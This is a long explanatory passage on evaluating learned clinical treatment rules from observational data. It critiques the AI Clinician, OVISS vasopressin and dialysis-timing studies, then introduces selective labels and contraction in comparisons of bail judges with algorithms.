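If a rule recommends exactly one action in each situation, any patient whose doctor departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore evaluated a softened version, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and divides the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. Every patient then has a positive weight, but each disagreement still makes that weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement on an equally common action would. Almost all of the weight still goes to the patients whose treatment matched the rule most closely, and counting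 the patients with non-zero weights would no longer reveal this.

The paper's other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses roughly matched the AI Clinician's suggestions. This concordance analysis has the faults described earlier.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Earlier in 2018, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues) had shown how fragile such evaluations are. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team, trained their own rules on sepsis patients from the same Boston database, also with four-hour steps and 25 actions, so their results apply to the method and not to the AI Clinician itself.

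On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned rule. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, though the formula above would give the same number or a lower one. These patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common action in each state matched the treatment of only 167 patients from beginning to end.

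With so few matches, the answer depended on the estimator. Importance sampling without rescaled weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A model-based estimate put the learned rule at 70, although a value of 50 would already have meant that nobody died. A weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned rule, but it relied partly on the same optimistic model. Under a weighted estimator without the model, the learned rule had no clear advantage, and never treating anyone seemed to do best. These scores discount later outcomes more heavily than the AI Clinician's scores did, so the two sets are not comparable.

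A rule of never treating patients looks good because the only patients whose care matched it are those who never needed treatment. In principle, the weights correct for this by counting the sickest untreated patients more heavily. But if every very sick patient was treated, the records contain no very sick untreated patients to weight.

Rare actions can also mislead the algorithm while it is learning. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many of them die anyway, so an action that doctors rarely tried can look better than one with a long record of deaths. Chance makes this worse. Suppose doctors used each of ten unusual doses on five patients in the same state, and every dose has a true mortality of 22%. There is a 97% chance that at least one dose will have no deaths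 among its five patients, and an algorithm that selects for the lowest observed mortality will pick such a dose.

They also tested the method of plotting mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. The graph for the learned rule was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where doctors gave the recommended dose. Graphs for a rule that picked doses at random and a rule that never treated anyone had the same shape. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels were so close to zero that nearly any rule would have produced this pattern.

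Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In the original paper's results, a rule of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Jeter and colleagues argued that the same evaluation gave almost no weight to difficult patients on whom the AI Clinician and the doctors disagreed. They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within a single step, so the record may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug. An algorithm could learn from this to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

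They then tried to rebuild the system with hourly steps. Their version had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, but for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter and colleagues had used their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. The objection is fair, and one patient's graph from a different model is weak evidence about the original.

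Their defence of the evaluation is less convincing. They agreed that the never-treat rule gets a high value because its estimate relies on the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician cannot have the same bias because it recommends plenty of vasopressors. This rules out an estimate based on untreated patients, but the estimate may still come from a small and unusual group whose doctors happened to choose the doses the AI Clinician recommends.

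They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. That may be reasonable support for a single decision, but it is very little for a sequence. If doctors took the recommended action 5% of the time, only 1 patient in 8,000 would match at all three steps of a three-step sequence. Their simulation of the doctors' own decisions predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. This checks the model well for common actions, but it doesn't test predictions about actions doctors seldom took.

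### How much depends on the setup

A learned rule can change even when the patient data stay the same. Gottesman and colleagues grouped their patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. The rules from the four later runs recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. If the rule depends this much on an arbitrary starting point, a favourable estimate for one version is weak evidence for the general approach.

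Later work on sepsis supports this. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that the learned rule is biased towards doing nothing when states mix different kinds of patients. It proposed a system that sorts doses into accepted, rejected and unobserved instead of recommending a single dose, so doctors can see where the records lack evidence. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours and treated step length as a central design choice.

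*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports tests in a simple navigation task and a diabetes simulator, where researchers could run each rule and measure its actual performance, which no database of real patients allows. Cutting the data into fixed time intervals made the learned rules significantly worse, and standard off-policy evaluation could fail to detect the drop.

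Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, asked whether the AI Clinician could be used earlier, in emergency departments, where clinicians make some of the pivotal decisions about sepsis. It was unclear whether those departments collect enough data for such a model. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, advises treating most recommendations from such systems as hypotheses to test rather than as prescriptions. That advice seems right for the AI Clinician too. Its developers wrote in their reply that it was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

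### What the remedies give up

When people rarely did what the rule recommends, analysts can get a steadier estimate in several ways, most of which work by changing what is being estimated.

| Remedy | Question the estimate then answers |
|---|---|
| Cap the largest weights | How would the rule do if fewer patients were of the kind where doctors rarely did what it recommends? |
| Restrict eligibility | How would the rule do among patients for whom doctors used every relevant action? |
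| Restrict the rule to common actions | How good is a rule that only chooses among things doctors often did? |
| Shift human choices slightly | What if doctors chose the treatment a little more often? |
| Learn pessimistically | How good is a rule that avoids poorly recorded actions? |
| Add synthetic data | The original question, if the real data can correct the synthetic data |

We can try the first four on the log in which doctors treated four high-risk patients, one of whom died. Weighting gives an estimated mortality of 16.0% under the rule, compared with 18.4% under the doctors.

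**Capping weights**, also called trimming, limits how many people one patient can represent. If the limit is 25 instead of 100, the effective sample size rises from 24 to 144. But high-risk patients make up 14% of the weighted sample instead of 40%, and the estimate for the rule falls to 12.1%. The rule's apparent advantage grows from 2.4 to 6.3 percentage points, mainly because its average is now taken over healthier patients than the doctors' average is.

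Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, used a related method for a rule that chooses fluids and vasopressors every 15 minutes during surgery. They compressed the range of the cumulative weights with a logarithm and a softmax function, which made the estimates more stable. If this compression changes the relative sizes of the weights, the weighted patients' outcomes no longer represent what would happen under the rule. Researchers should therefore report results at several levels of compression, including none.

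**Restricting eligibility** removes the patients about whom the data provide little evidence. If we require every action to have a probability of at least 5%, we exclude all 400 high-risk patients. Among the other 600, mortality is 10.0% under the rule and 10.7% under the doctors. This estimate is believable, but it leaves out the patients for whom the rule matters most. The analyst must recalculate the doctors' average for the same 600 patients and tell readers who was excluded.

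**Restricting the rule** keeps all 1,000 patients but forbids recommendations that doctors rarely followed. With the same 5% threshold, the rule can no longer recommend treatment for high-risk patients, so it recommends treatment for nobody. Mortality under the rule is 18.0%, only 0.4 percentage points lower than under the doctors' decisions. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction and argue that we cannot expect an algorithm to use the records to find an amazing treatment that no doctor ever tried. In a sequence of decisions, though, each action can be common while the whole sequence is rare. The AI Clinician's minimum of five recorded transitions did not guarantee that any patient had been treated as it recommended for three days.

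**Shifting human choices slightly** replaces "treat everyone in this group" with "treat them somewhat more often". One version multiplies the odds of treatment by a number δ. If doctors treat a patient with probability p, the new probability is

δp / (δp + 1 − p)

With δ = 2, the probability of treatment for high-risk patients rises from 1% to about 2%, and no patient's weight exceeds 2. Patients whom doctors never treat stay untreated, so the estimate doesn't need positivity. The drawback is that the change is tiny and would lower overall mortality by only about 0.04 points. In the original log, where doctors treated a quarter of high-risk patients, the same shift raises that share to 40% and lowers mortality by 0.6 points. Letting the rule decide for this group, which is a different proposal, would lower it by 3.0 points. Over many steps the weights multiply, so ten doublings of the odds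 could give a patient a weight of about 1,000.

A small shift is also how a hospital might realistically begin using a rule. Gottesman and colleagues suggest using current algorithms to find small changes to existing practice that deserve further study.

**Pessimistic learning** assigns lower values to actions that are rare in the records, so that the algorithm chooses them only if the evidence is strong. This makes it less likely to choose a rare dose that did well by chance, but it may also reject a rare treatment that really is better. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys the theory. The guarantees depend on how well the records cover the situations that the target rule would lead to. If coverage is poor, the guarantees become uninformative, however simple the problem is otherwise. Steier then advises reporting an interval for the rule's value and not deploying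 the rule until more data are available.

A rule learned with a pessimistic method still needs evaluating. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such a method to learn when to give steroids. They then evaluated the rule with an outcome model, which estimated its value at 1.94 and the doctors' at 1.84. Survival scored +1 and death −1, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the doctors' average from survival alone should be about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version with small daily bonuses for improvement, but the largest possible bonuses over seven days would raise that average only to about 1.3. Unless the reported values are on some other scale, the model badly overestimates the doctors' known results, and the difference of 0.10 between the two values means very little.

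The choice of patients adds an overlap problem. The learned rule recommends steroids less often than the doctors gave them, but the study excluded patients with no record of receiving them. It therefore has no data on patients who went without steroids throughout, although the rule shifts treatment in that direction.

Some researchers also report how often a pessimistic rule agrees with doctors, as in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026). This can flag strange recommendations, but it cannot show that a rule is better than the doctors, because a rule that always agreed with them would change nothing.

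**Synthetic data** can fill out a small dataset with artificial patients whose treatment follows the rule. A generative model learns from real records how patients respond, then produces new sequences. If that model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) developed two ways to calculate confidence intervals that allow for this error. CP-Gen estimates a rule's value for patients who start in a particular state, and DR-PPI estimates its average value across all patients.

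DR-PPI works much like the doubly robust estimator. It averages the outcomes of the synthetic patients and adds a correction based on the difference between real and synthetic outcomes, after reweighting the real outcomes to represent the rule. Mandyam and colleagues tested their methods on inventory control, robot control, simulated sepsis treatment and real hospital records. The intervals had the correct coverage and were at least as narrow as those from the best valid methods that use only real data.

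The theory assumes that the analyst knows the probability of each past decision. That is realistic if software made the decisions, but if doctors made them, the analyst has to estimate it. The correction also requires real patients whose treatment was similar to what the rule recommends.

*EHR-MPC* (2026), which tests sepsis treatment on simulated patients, suggests comparing simulation with importance sampling, because neither is sufficient alone and agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result. Agreement helps when the two methods would fail for different reasons, but both use the same records. In the log above, any check on how treated high-risk patients fare would still depend on four people.

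## What did two intensive-care studies establish?

The AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. In two more recent studies, research teams learned rules for simpler decisions, such as whether to start a drug this hour or whether to start dialysis today. With only two options at each step, doctors are more likely to have done what the rule recommends. Both teams tested their rules on patients from other hospitals and estimated large benefits.

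### OVISS and the decision to start vasopressin

In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that organs may not get enough blood. Doctors first try to raise the pressure with the vasopressor norepinephrine. If that isn't enough, they can add the hormone vasopressin, but there is little agreement on when to do so. In the OVISS study, doctors at one Boston hospital gave vasopressin to almost half of their patients, while doctors at a group of Pennsylvania hospitals gave it to about a quarter.

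In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They divided up to 120 hours of each record into one-hour steps. At each step the algorithm used 14 changing measurements and fixed facts such as age to decide whether to start vasopressin. They then evaluated the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

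The algorithm learned to maximize a score that combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). According to Murray and colleagues, a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. They warn that small rewards, repeated hour after hour, can outweigh the penalty for death. With these values, twenty hours of falling doses would offset one death. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, so an algorithm with this score might recommend it to most patients even if it had no effect on survival.

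The learned rule did recommend it to most patients.

| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at the start (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule gives the drug to nearly three times as many people, which is a bigger change than its effect on timing. The median start is only an hour earlier under the rule, although the two medians describe different groups of patients.

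### How many patients had the treatment the rule recommends

Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to compare the rule's average score with the doctors'. The rule scored 31 points higher (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among 628 California patients whose records they had not used to learn the rule, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

The points are hard to interpret. If a death lowers the score by 20 points, no rule can gain more than 20 on the mortality part of the score, but the reported gain on that part is 29. The researchers must have rescaled the scores at some stage, so we can't convert a gain of 31 points into a number of lives saved.

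The overlap between the rule and the doctors matters more. The published counts for the 10,217 patients imply the following table.

| | Doctors started vasopressin | Doctors never started it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would start it | 2,362 | 6,522 |
| Rule would not start it | 824 | 509 |

The rule and the doctors both started vasopressin for 2,362 patients, but only 338 of these (14%) got it in the hour the rule recommended. Those 338 are 4% of the 8,884 patients whom the rule would treat. For another 509 patients, neither the rule nor the doctors started vasopressin, so in total 847 patients (8%) had the treatment the rule recommends from beginning to end.

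If the evaluation used only exact matches, each of the 338 would have to represent about 26 patients. Even with equal weights within each of the two matching groups, the effective sample size would be about 440, and unequal weights would reduce it further. The main article doesn't report an effective sample size. A softened rule, like the one in the AI Clinician evaluation, would give some weight to near matches but would add no patients who got vasopressin at the recommended time.

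### What the odds ratio compares

The best-known result from OVISS is an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). Kalimouttou and colleagues checked hour by hour whether the doctor's action matched the rule's. They then compared the odds of death with and without a match, weighting the data to adjust for recorded differences between patients.

This is a concordance analysis, so its baseline is treatment that disagreed with the rule, not usual care. Reports of the study have blurred this distinction. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* describes a 19% reduction in the odds of death "compared with usual care". Since the doctors and the rule disagreed about most patients, the two comparisons may be closer here than in a study where disagreement is rare. But we can't work out from the odds ratio alone how many deaths there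 would have been if the rule had decided every case.

A smaller study, *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), found an association between following a protocol and survival. It examined 155 patients at a hospital where the protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high when doctors departed from it (1.08 to 4.85).

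The OVISS rule's median starting dose is 0.20, so it would violate this protocol for more than half of the patients it treats. Yet agreement with the rule and agreement with the protocol were each associated with lower mortality.

The patients whose doctors followed the protocol may have done better because more of them had milder shock. Of these 98 patients, 63 never needed enough norepinephrine to reach the protocol's threshold for vasopressin, so their doctors followed the protocol by not giving it. Of the other 57 patients, 38 reached the threshold but didn't get the drug. de Nadal adjusted for several measures of severity but warns that confounding may remain. OVISS adjusted for the patients' condition hour by hour, which is better, but it could only use what was in the records.

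### How much hidden information would explain the result

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. Because death was common in these patients, the calculation uses the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, and its inverse, 1.11, gives the reported E-value. For the confidence limit closer to 1, which is 0.91, the same calculation gives about 1.27.

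A hidden fact could therefore explain the whole estimate if it raised the risk of death by 46% and was 46% more common when doctors departed from the rule. With both figures at 27%, it could move the interval to include no effect. (The paper describes a confounder that increases both agreement with the rule and mortality. That would make the rule look worse than it is, so it could not explain the apparent benefit.)

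Plausible unmeasured confounders include the source of the infection, the microbes involved and how quickly doctors dealt with the source, for example by draining an abscess. Murray and colleagues add antibiotics and other vasopressors. Kalimouttou and colleagues explain that some of this information was missing and some would not be available to a doctor choosing a vasopressor. If a doctor would not have a fact when choosing, that justifies leaving it out of the rule, but it does not justify leaving it out of the adjustment for confounding.

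Attentive care is another possible confounder, since patients given vasopressin early may have done better because their doctors watched them more closely. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring, but they include this among the ways the rule might improve outcomes. Software that recommends vasopressin would not necessarily make doctors monitor patients more closely.

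Even some recorded facts may be unreliable. In the Boston database, 1% of patients were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 57% in the Pennsylvania database. This gap is probably due at least partly to differences in how the databases record ventilation. Murray and colleagues also doubt that researchers can reliably identify septic shock by the study's definition in two of the three outside databases. Those two supplied 39% of the patients.

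### The negative controls and the sensitivity analyses

The OVISS team ran two negative controls and found no clear association in either. One tested whether agreement with the rule predicted that a death would fall in an odd-numbered hour instead of an even-numbered one (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This result offers little reassurance, because the test would usually find no clear association even with severe confounding. Untreated infection or poor care might kill a patient, but neither would make the death more likely at hour 31 than at hour 32.

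The other control replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock begins. Agreement with that rule had an odds ratio for death of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). This is an odd control, because OVISS is supposed to support early vasopressin and this rule gives it to everyone. If early treatment helps most patients, agreement with the rule should have gone along with lower mortality. The learned rule might still be better because it picks the right hour for each patient, but then the benefit comes from precise timing, and the study's evidence on that comes from a few hundred patients.

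The team also varied several choices in the analysis.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death with agreement |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Pennsylvania only, adding facts about the unit and hospital | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Two-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weight for each part of the score | Not statistically significant |

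The discount factor determines how heavily the algorithm weights future outcomes. A death one day away counts for 79% of its full penalty with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, but only 29% with 0.95.

A benefit may remain even when a result loses statistical significance, and the intervals in the table overlap. Some of these changes also give death less weight in the algorithm, so a weaker association with mortality is not surprising. Murray and colleagues ask for the opposite test, in which the smaller rewards can never exceed the penalty for death. The two-hour result is more concerning, because nothing about septic shock makes one hour the correct interval, and a real advantage for the rule should not depend much on that choice.

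OVISS also compared agreement with the learned rule to agreement with three simple rules, all of which did worse than the doctors' observed care. One required a lactate above 4 mmol/L, another a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 µg/kg/min, and the third blood pressure that was still low 12 hours after shock began. Murray and colleagues propose lower thresholds of 2 mmol/L, 0.25 µg/kg/min, or six hours.

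Kalimouttou and colleagues defend their findings by pointing to similar results across the databases and to physiological reasons why vasopressin might help. For example, patients in septic shock often have too little of the hormone, and the drug may protect the kidneys. The agreement between databases makes overfitting to the California patients less likely. It is weaker evidence against confounding, because doctors in all of these hospitals could see things the records left out. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects and call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

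### What trials of vasopressin have found

Earlier trials mostly tested whether patients should get vasopressin at all. VASST was the largest one discussed in *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. It randomized 778 patients to norepinephrine alone or with vasopressin and found no overall survival benefit. In patients with less severe shock, 28-day mortality was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup in support of their rule, but the test for whether vasopressin's effect differed by severity gave a p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence that it did.

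Murray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of trials of vasopressin and related drugs in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). They consider the OVISS result larger than expected from this evidence. But the approximate risk ratio of 0.90 from OVISS falls inside the trials' interval, so the trials did not rule out an effect of that size. The trials also did not test the timing of treatment.

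VASSPR, a large randomized trial that reported results in October 2026, tested it. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between two strategies, with each hospital's first strategy chosen at random. Doctors would add vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine, or its equivalent in other drugs, reached 0.1 µg/kg/min under one strategy and 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other. They could depart from either strategy when they thought a patient needed something else.

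The trial included 3,959 adults and found no significant difference in survival over 28 days, according to Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that earlier treatment improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. One of those outcomes, the number of days alive without dialysis, was the main secondary outcome in VASSPR. It is relevant to OVISS because agreement with the rule in the OVISS records was associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis (odds ratio 0.47, 0.46 to 0.49).

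VASSPR compared two fixed thresholds and did not test the learned rule, which also uses lactate, organ failure and time since the shock began. But the trial's thresholds are further apart than the median doses at which the OVISS rule and the doctors started vasopressin (0.20 and 0.37). If starting at a lower dose were enough to save many lives, VASSPR would have had a good chance of detecting it. The physician CHEST Physician interviewed about OVISS said it did not show that the algorithm was better than clinicians. She thought it did show that outcomes are better with earlier vasopressin, but VASSPR makes that conclusion doubtful too.

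A small benefit remains possible. Peltan and colleagues planned for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5.4-percentage-point drop in mortality. With the number the trial enrolled, the detectable drop would be roughly 4 points. A relative risk of 0.90 would lower the 33% mortality they expected by only 3.3 points, which is less than that detectable drop.

Another trial of early vasopressin, NCT06709573, is much smaller. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists it as recruiting 300 patients at one site, the Cleveland Clinic, as of March 2026. It mainly tests whether software in the hospital's record system can create two groups that start vasopressin at clearly different times. Even if it succeeds, it will be too small to settle whether early treatment saves lives.

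### A rule for starting dialysis

The researchers who named the average rule effect also helped estimate one in a 2024 study of when to start dialysis after severe kidney injury. Dialysis can save a patient's life when the kidneys fail, but it is invasive, and some patients recover without it. Several randomized trials had compared early with delayed dialysis and found no significant difference on average. The researchers hoped to do better by choosing each patient's starting day individually.

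The rule was learned from the records of 3,748 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. It decides whether to recommend dialysis only at 0, 24 and 48 hours after a patient's kidney injury becomes severe, and it never reverses a recommendation to start. The outcome was the number of days out of the first 60 that a patient spent alive and outside hospital, with zero for anyone who died in hospital.

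To learn the rule, the researchers worked backwards from the last decision. Among patients still without dialysis on the third day, they estimated how starting it would change the outcome, given the patient's recorded condition. They then adjusted each patient's outcome to what it would have been under the best third-day decision. They used these adjusted outcomes to repeat the analysis for the second day, and then did the same for the first. The estimated value of waiting on one day therefore includes the chance to make a good decision the next.

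Of the two resulting strategies, the "crude" one starts dialysis whenever a patient's estimated benefit is above zero. The "stringent" one starts it only if the whole 95% confidence interval for that benefit is above zero.

In the learning stage, the researchers excluded patients who died within three days, which looks risky. They reasoned that no dialysis strategy would have let these patients leave hospital, and that may be true of most of them. But dialysis can correct a dangerous level of potassium, and an algorithm trained without early deaths cannot learn that dialysis prevents some of them. The researchers kept such patients in the later evaluation to avoid selection bias.

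### Why data from randomized trials did not make the test randomized

The researchers evaluated both strategies on 931 patients from two French trials, AKIKI and AKIKI2. AKIKI randomly assigned patients to early or delayed dialysis. AKIKI2 followed patients under the delayed strategy and randomly assigned those who met certain criteria to continue with it or wait even longer.

The baseline was the delayed strategy, which guidelines recommend. The evaluation therefore left out AKIKI's early arm and the patients in AKIKI2 who had to wait longer. Removing that second group would have left too few of the sicker patients, so the researchers counted similar patients from the standard arm twice. This brought the sample to 1,068.

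Almost everyone in this sample was thus under the same strategy, and chance did not decide who started dialysis on which day. Doctors started it when a patient met one of the trial's criteria:

- severe excess of potassium or acid in the blood
- fluid in the lungs that did not respond to drugs
- very little urine for more than 72 hours
- a high level of urea in the blood

The sicker patients were more likely to meet them, so the researchers still had to assume no unmeasured confounding.

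The model of the doctors' decisions used urea, potassium, blood acidity and urine output. It had no direct measure of fluid in the lungs, a likely confounder since the trial's protocol instructed doctors to start dialysis because of it. The model of outcomes included an organ failure score, which reflects breathing problems only roughly.

The protocol also creates a problem with positivity, because the more closely doctors followed it, the fewer patients started dialysis without meeting a criterion. The data therefore contain few cases for learning a strategy that would start dialysis before a criterion is met. The early arm of AKIKI contained such cases, but the evaluation excluded that arm.

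That arm could have supported a randomized test of part of the crude strategy. Among the patients for whom the crude strategy recommends dialysis on the first day, some had been randomly assigned to early dialysis and others to the delayed strategy. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes would estimate the benefit of that recommendation without adjustment for confounding. Testing the recommendations for the second and third days would require randomizing patients again each day, which nobody had done for dialysis.

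The trials still improved the evaluation by defining who was eligible and when follow-up began. Their delayed strategy was also a clearer baseline than what a group of hospitals happened to do, and the test patients came from a different country and a later period than the patients used for learning.

### Gains that are too large and too uncertain

Under the delayed strategy, patients spent an average of 14.2 of the 60 days alive and out of hospital.

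| | Delayed strategy | Crude strategy | Stringent strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis within three days | 38% | 53% | 14% |
| Death in hospital | 45% | 41% | 38% |
| Gain in days out of hospital | – | 13.7 (−5.3 to 35.7) | 14.9 (−3.2 to 39.2) |

Both estimated gains would roughly double the average, but both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a very large benefit. The researchers acknowledge that neither gain was statistically significant and recommend prospective testing.

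The size of the estimates is a reason to doubt them. A strategy can help only patients whose treatment it changes. Under the stringent strategy, 14% of patients would start dialysis within three days, compared with 38% under the delayed one. If no patient were in both groups, the two strategies would treat 52% of patients differently, and any overlap would lower that figure. To raise the overall average by 14.9 days, those patients would have to gain an average of more than 28 days out of hospital. Changing the start of dialysis within a three-day window seems very unlikely to do that.

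The gain had been 6.6 days among the Boston patients the algorithm learned from. Rules usually perform worse on new patients, but here the gain more than doubled. Differences in the patients and the baseline may explain some of the increase. The estimate is also so imprecise that it could have doubled by chance.

One result does agree with randomized evidence. The researchers estimated that starting dialysis in everyone within 24 hours would do about as well as the delayed strategy or worse, and the trials of early dialysis had also found no significant benefit. This gives some support to the method for a strategy that treats all patients alike, but the learned strategies depend on differences between patients.

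### What each study supports

| | OVISS | Dialysis study |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per patient | Up to 120, one per hour | Up to 3, one per day |
| Patients in the outside test | 10,217 | 931 |
| Main comparison | Agreement against disagreement, for death | Learned strategy against delayed strategy |
| Main result | Odds ratio 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) | Gains of 13.7 and 14.9 days, with intervals that include zero |
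| Main weakness | Hidden information and few exact matches | Too little data, and daily decisions that nobody randomized |

The dialysis study is the better model for estimating whether a rule beats current decisions. It compares each strategy with a defined form of current practice and measures the difference in days, which patients and hospitals can understand. It also involves three decisions instead of 120, so far more patients can have treatment that matches the rule from beginning to end.

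The OVISS result is more precise, but it measures the effect of doctors agreeing with the rule, and most of the checks on it are weak or unfavourable. It was a reasonable argument for a trial of earlier vasopressin, but it did not show that the algorithm makes better decisions than doctors. Now that VASSPR has found no benefit from a lower threshold, the case for the rule depends on its ability to pick the right patients and the right hour. Nobody can judge that ability well from the 338 patients whose doctors started vasopressin when the rule would have.

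A more precise estimate for dialysis would take far more data. The interval around the crude strategy's gain extends about 20 days on either side. That margin would have to shrink to 5 days or less to reliably distinguish a more believable gain of 5 days from zero. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this would require about 17 times as many patients, or roughly 16,000.

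## Can differences between human decision-makers replace the missing experiment?

Nobody randomized when the French patients started dialysis or when the OVISS patients started vasopressin. In some institutions, however, cases are assigned by chance to people who decide differently. A defendant in New York City, for example, appears before whichever judge is on duty. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%, similar defendants get different decisions because they appeared before different judges.

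The judge's leniency is then an instrument, like bed occupancy in the British intensive-care study. It affects who goes free but is unrelated to how risky the defendants are. Economists have used it to compare bail judges with algorithms, which is otherwise difficult because we can't observe what would have happened to each defendant under the opposite decision.

### Outcomes that only a release reveals

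A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or is released. Released defendants may miss their court date or commit a new crime. Jailed defendants have no chance to do either, so the records don't show what they would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this situation. "Label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome, and the judge's decisions select which cases have one.

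Let Y be 1 if a defendant misses court and 0 otherwise. Y is 0 for everyone in jail, so we know the average of Y under the judges' decisions. How much we know about the average under the algorithm depends on how it disagrees with the judges. If the algorithm would jail someone the judge released, Y under the algorithm is 0, with no assumption about confounding needed. If the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, Y could be 0 or 1.

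Judges may see things that the records leave out, which makes those missing outcomes hard to guess. A judge may notice that one defendant is confused about the date and that another's mother has come to court and promises to bring him back. Even if the two have identical records, the judge may jail the first and release the second for these reasons, so the second is a poor guide to how the first would have behaved if released.

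*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that the usual corrections for an unrepresentative sample can fail even if judges see nothing beyond the records. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to reweight, which is the positivity problem again. The paper proposes using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing outcomes. That may help to train a model, but it cannot be used to test the experts, because it treats their agreement as evidence that they were right.

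### Contraction, step by step

An algorithm can always reduce missed court dates by jailing more people, so a fair comparison with judges has to hold the number jailed fixed. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) does this with a method called contraction, which shrinks the group released by lenient judges until it is as small as the group released by strict ones.

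Suppose that lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 defendants, and that chance decides who sees whom. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judges release 800, of whom 144 miss court. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judges released. The records show what all of them did.
2. Rank them by the risk that the algorithm predicts from the recorded facts. (The analyst must have trained the algorithm on other cases.)
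3. Count the riskiest as jailed, one by one, until 800 remain free.
4. Compare the number of missed court dates among those 800 with the strict judges' 144.

Say that 50 of the 100 riskiest had missed court, including 36 of the riskiest 60.

| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judges | 800 | 144 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm jails 60 more | 840 | 144 |
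| Lenient judges, then the algorithm jails 100 more | 800 | 130 |

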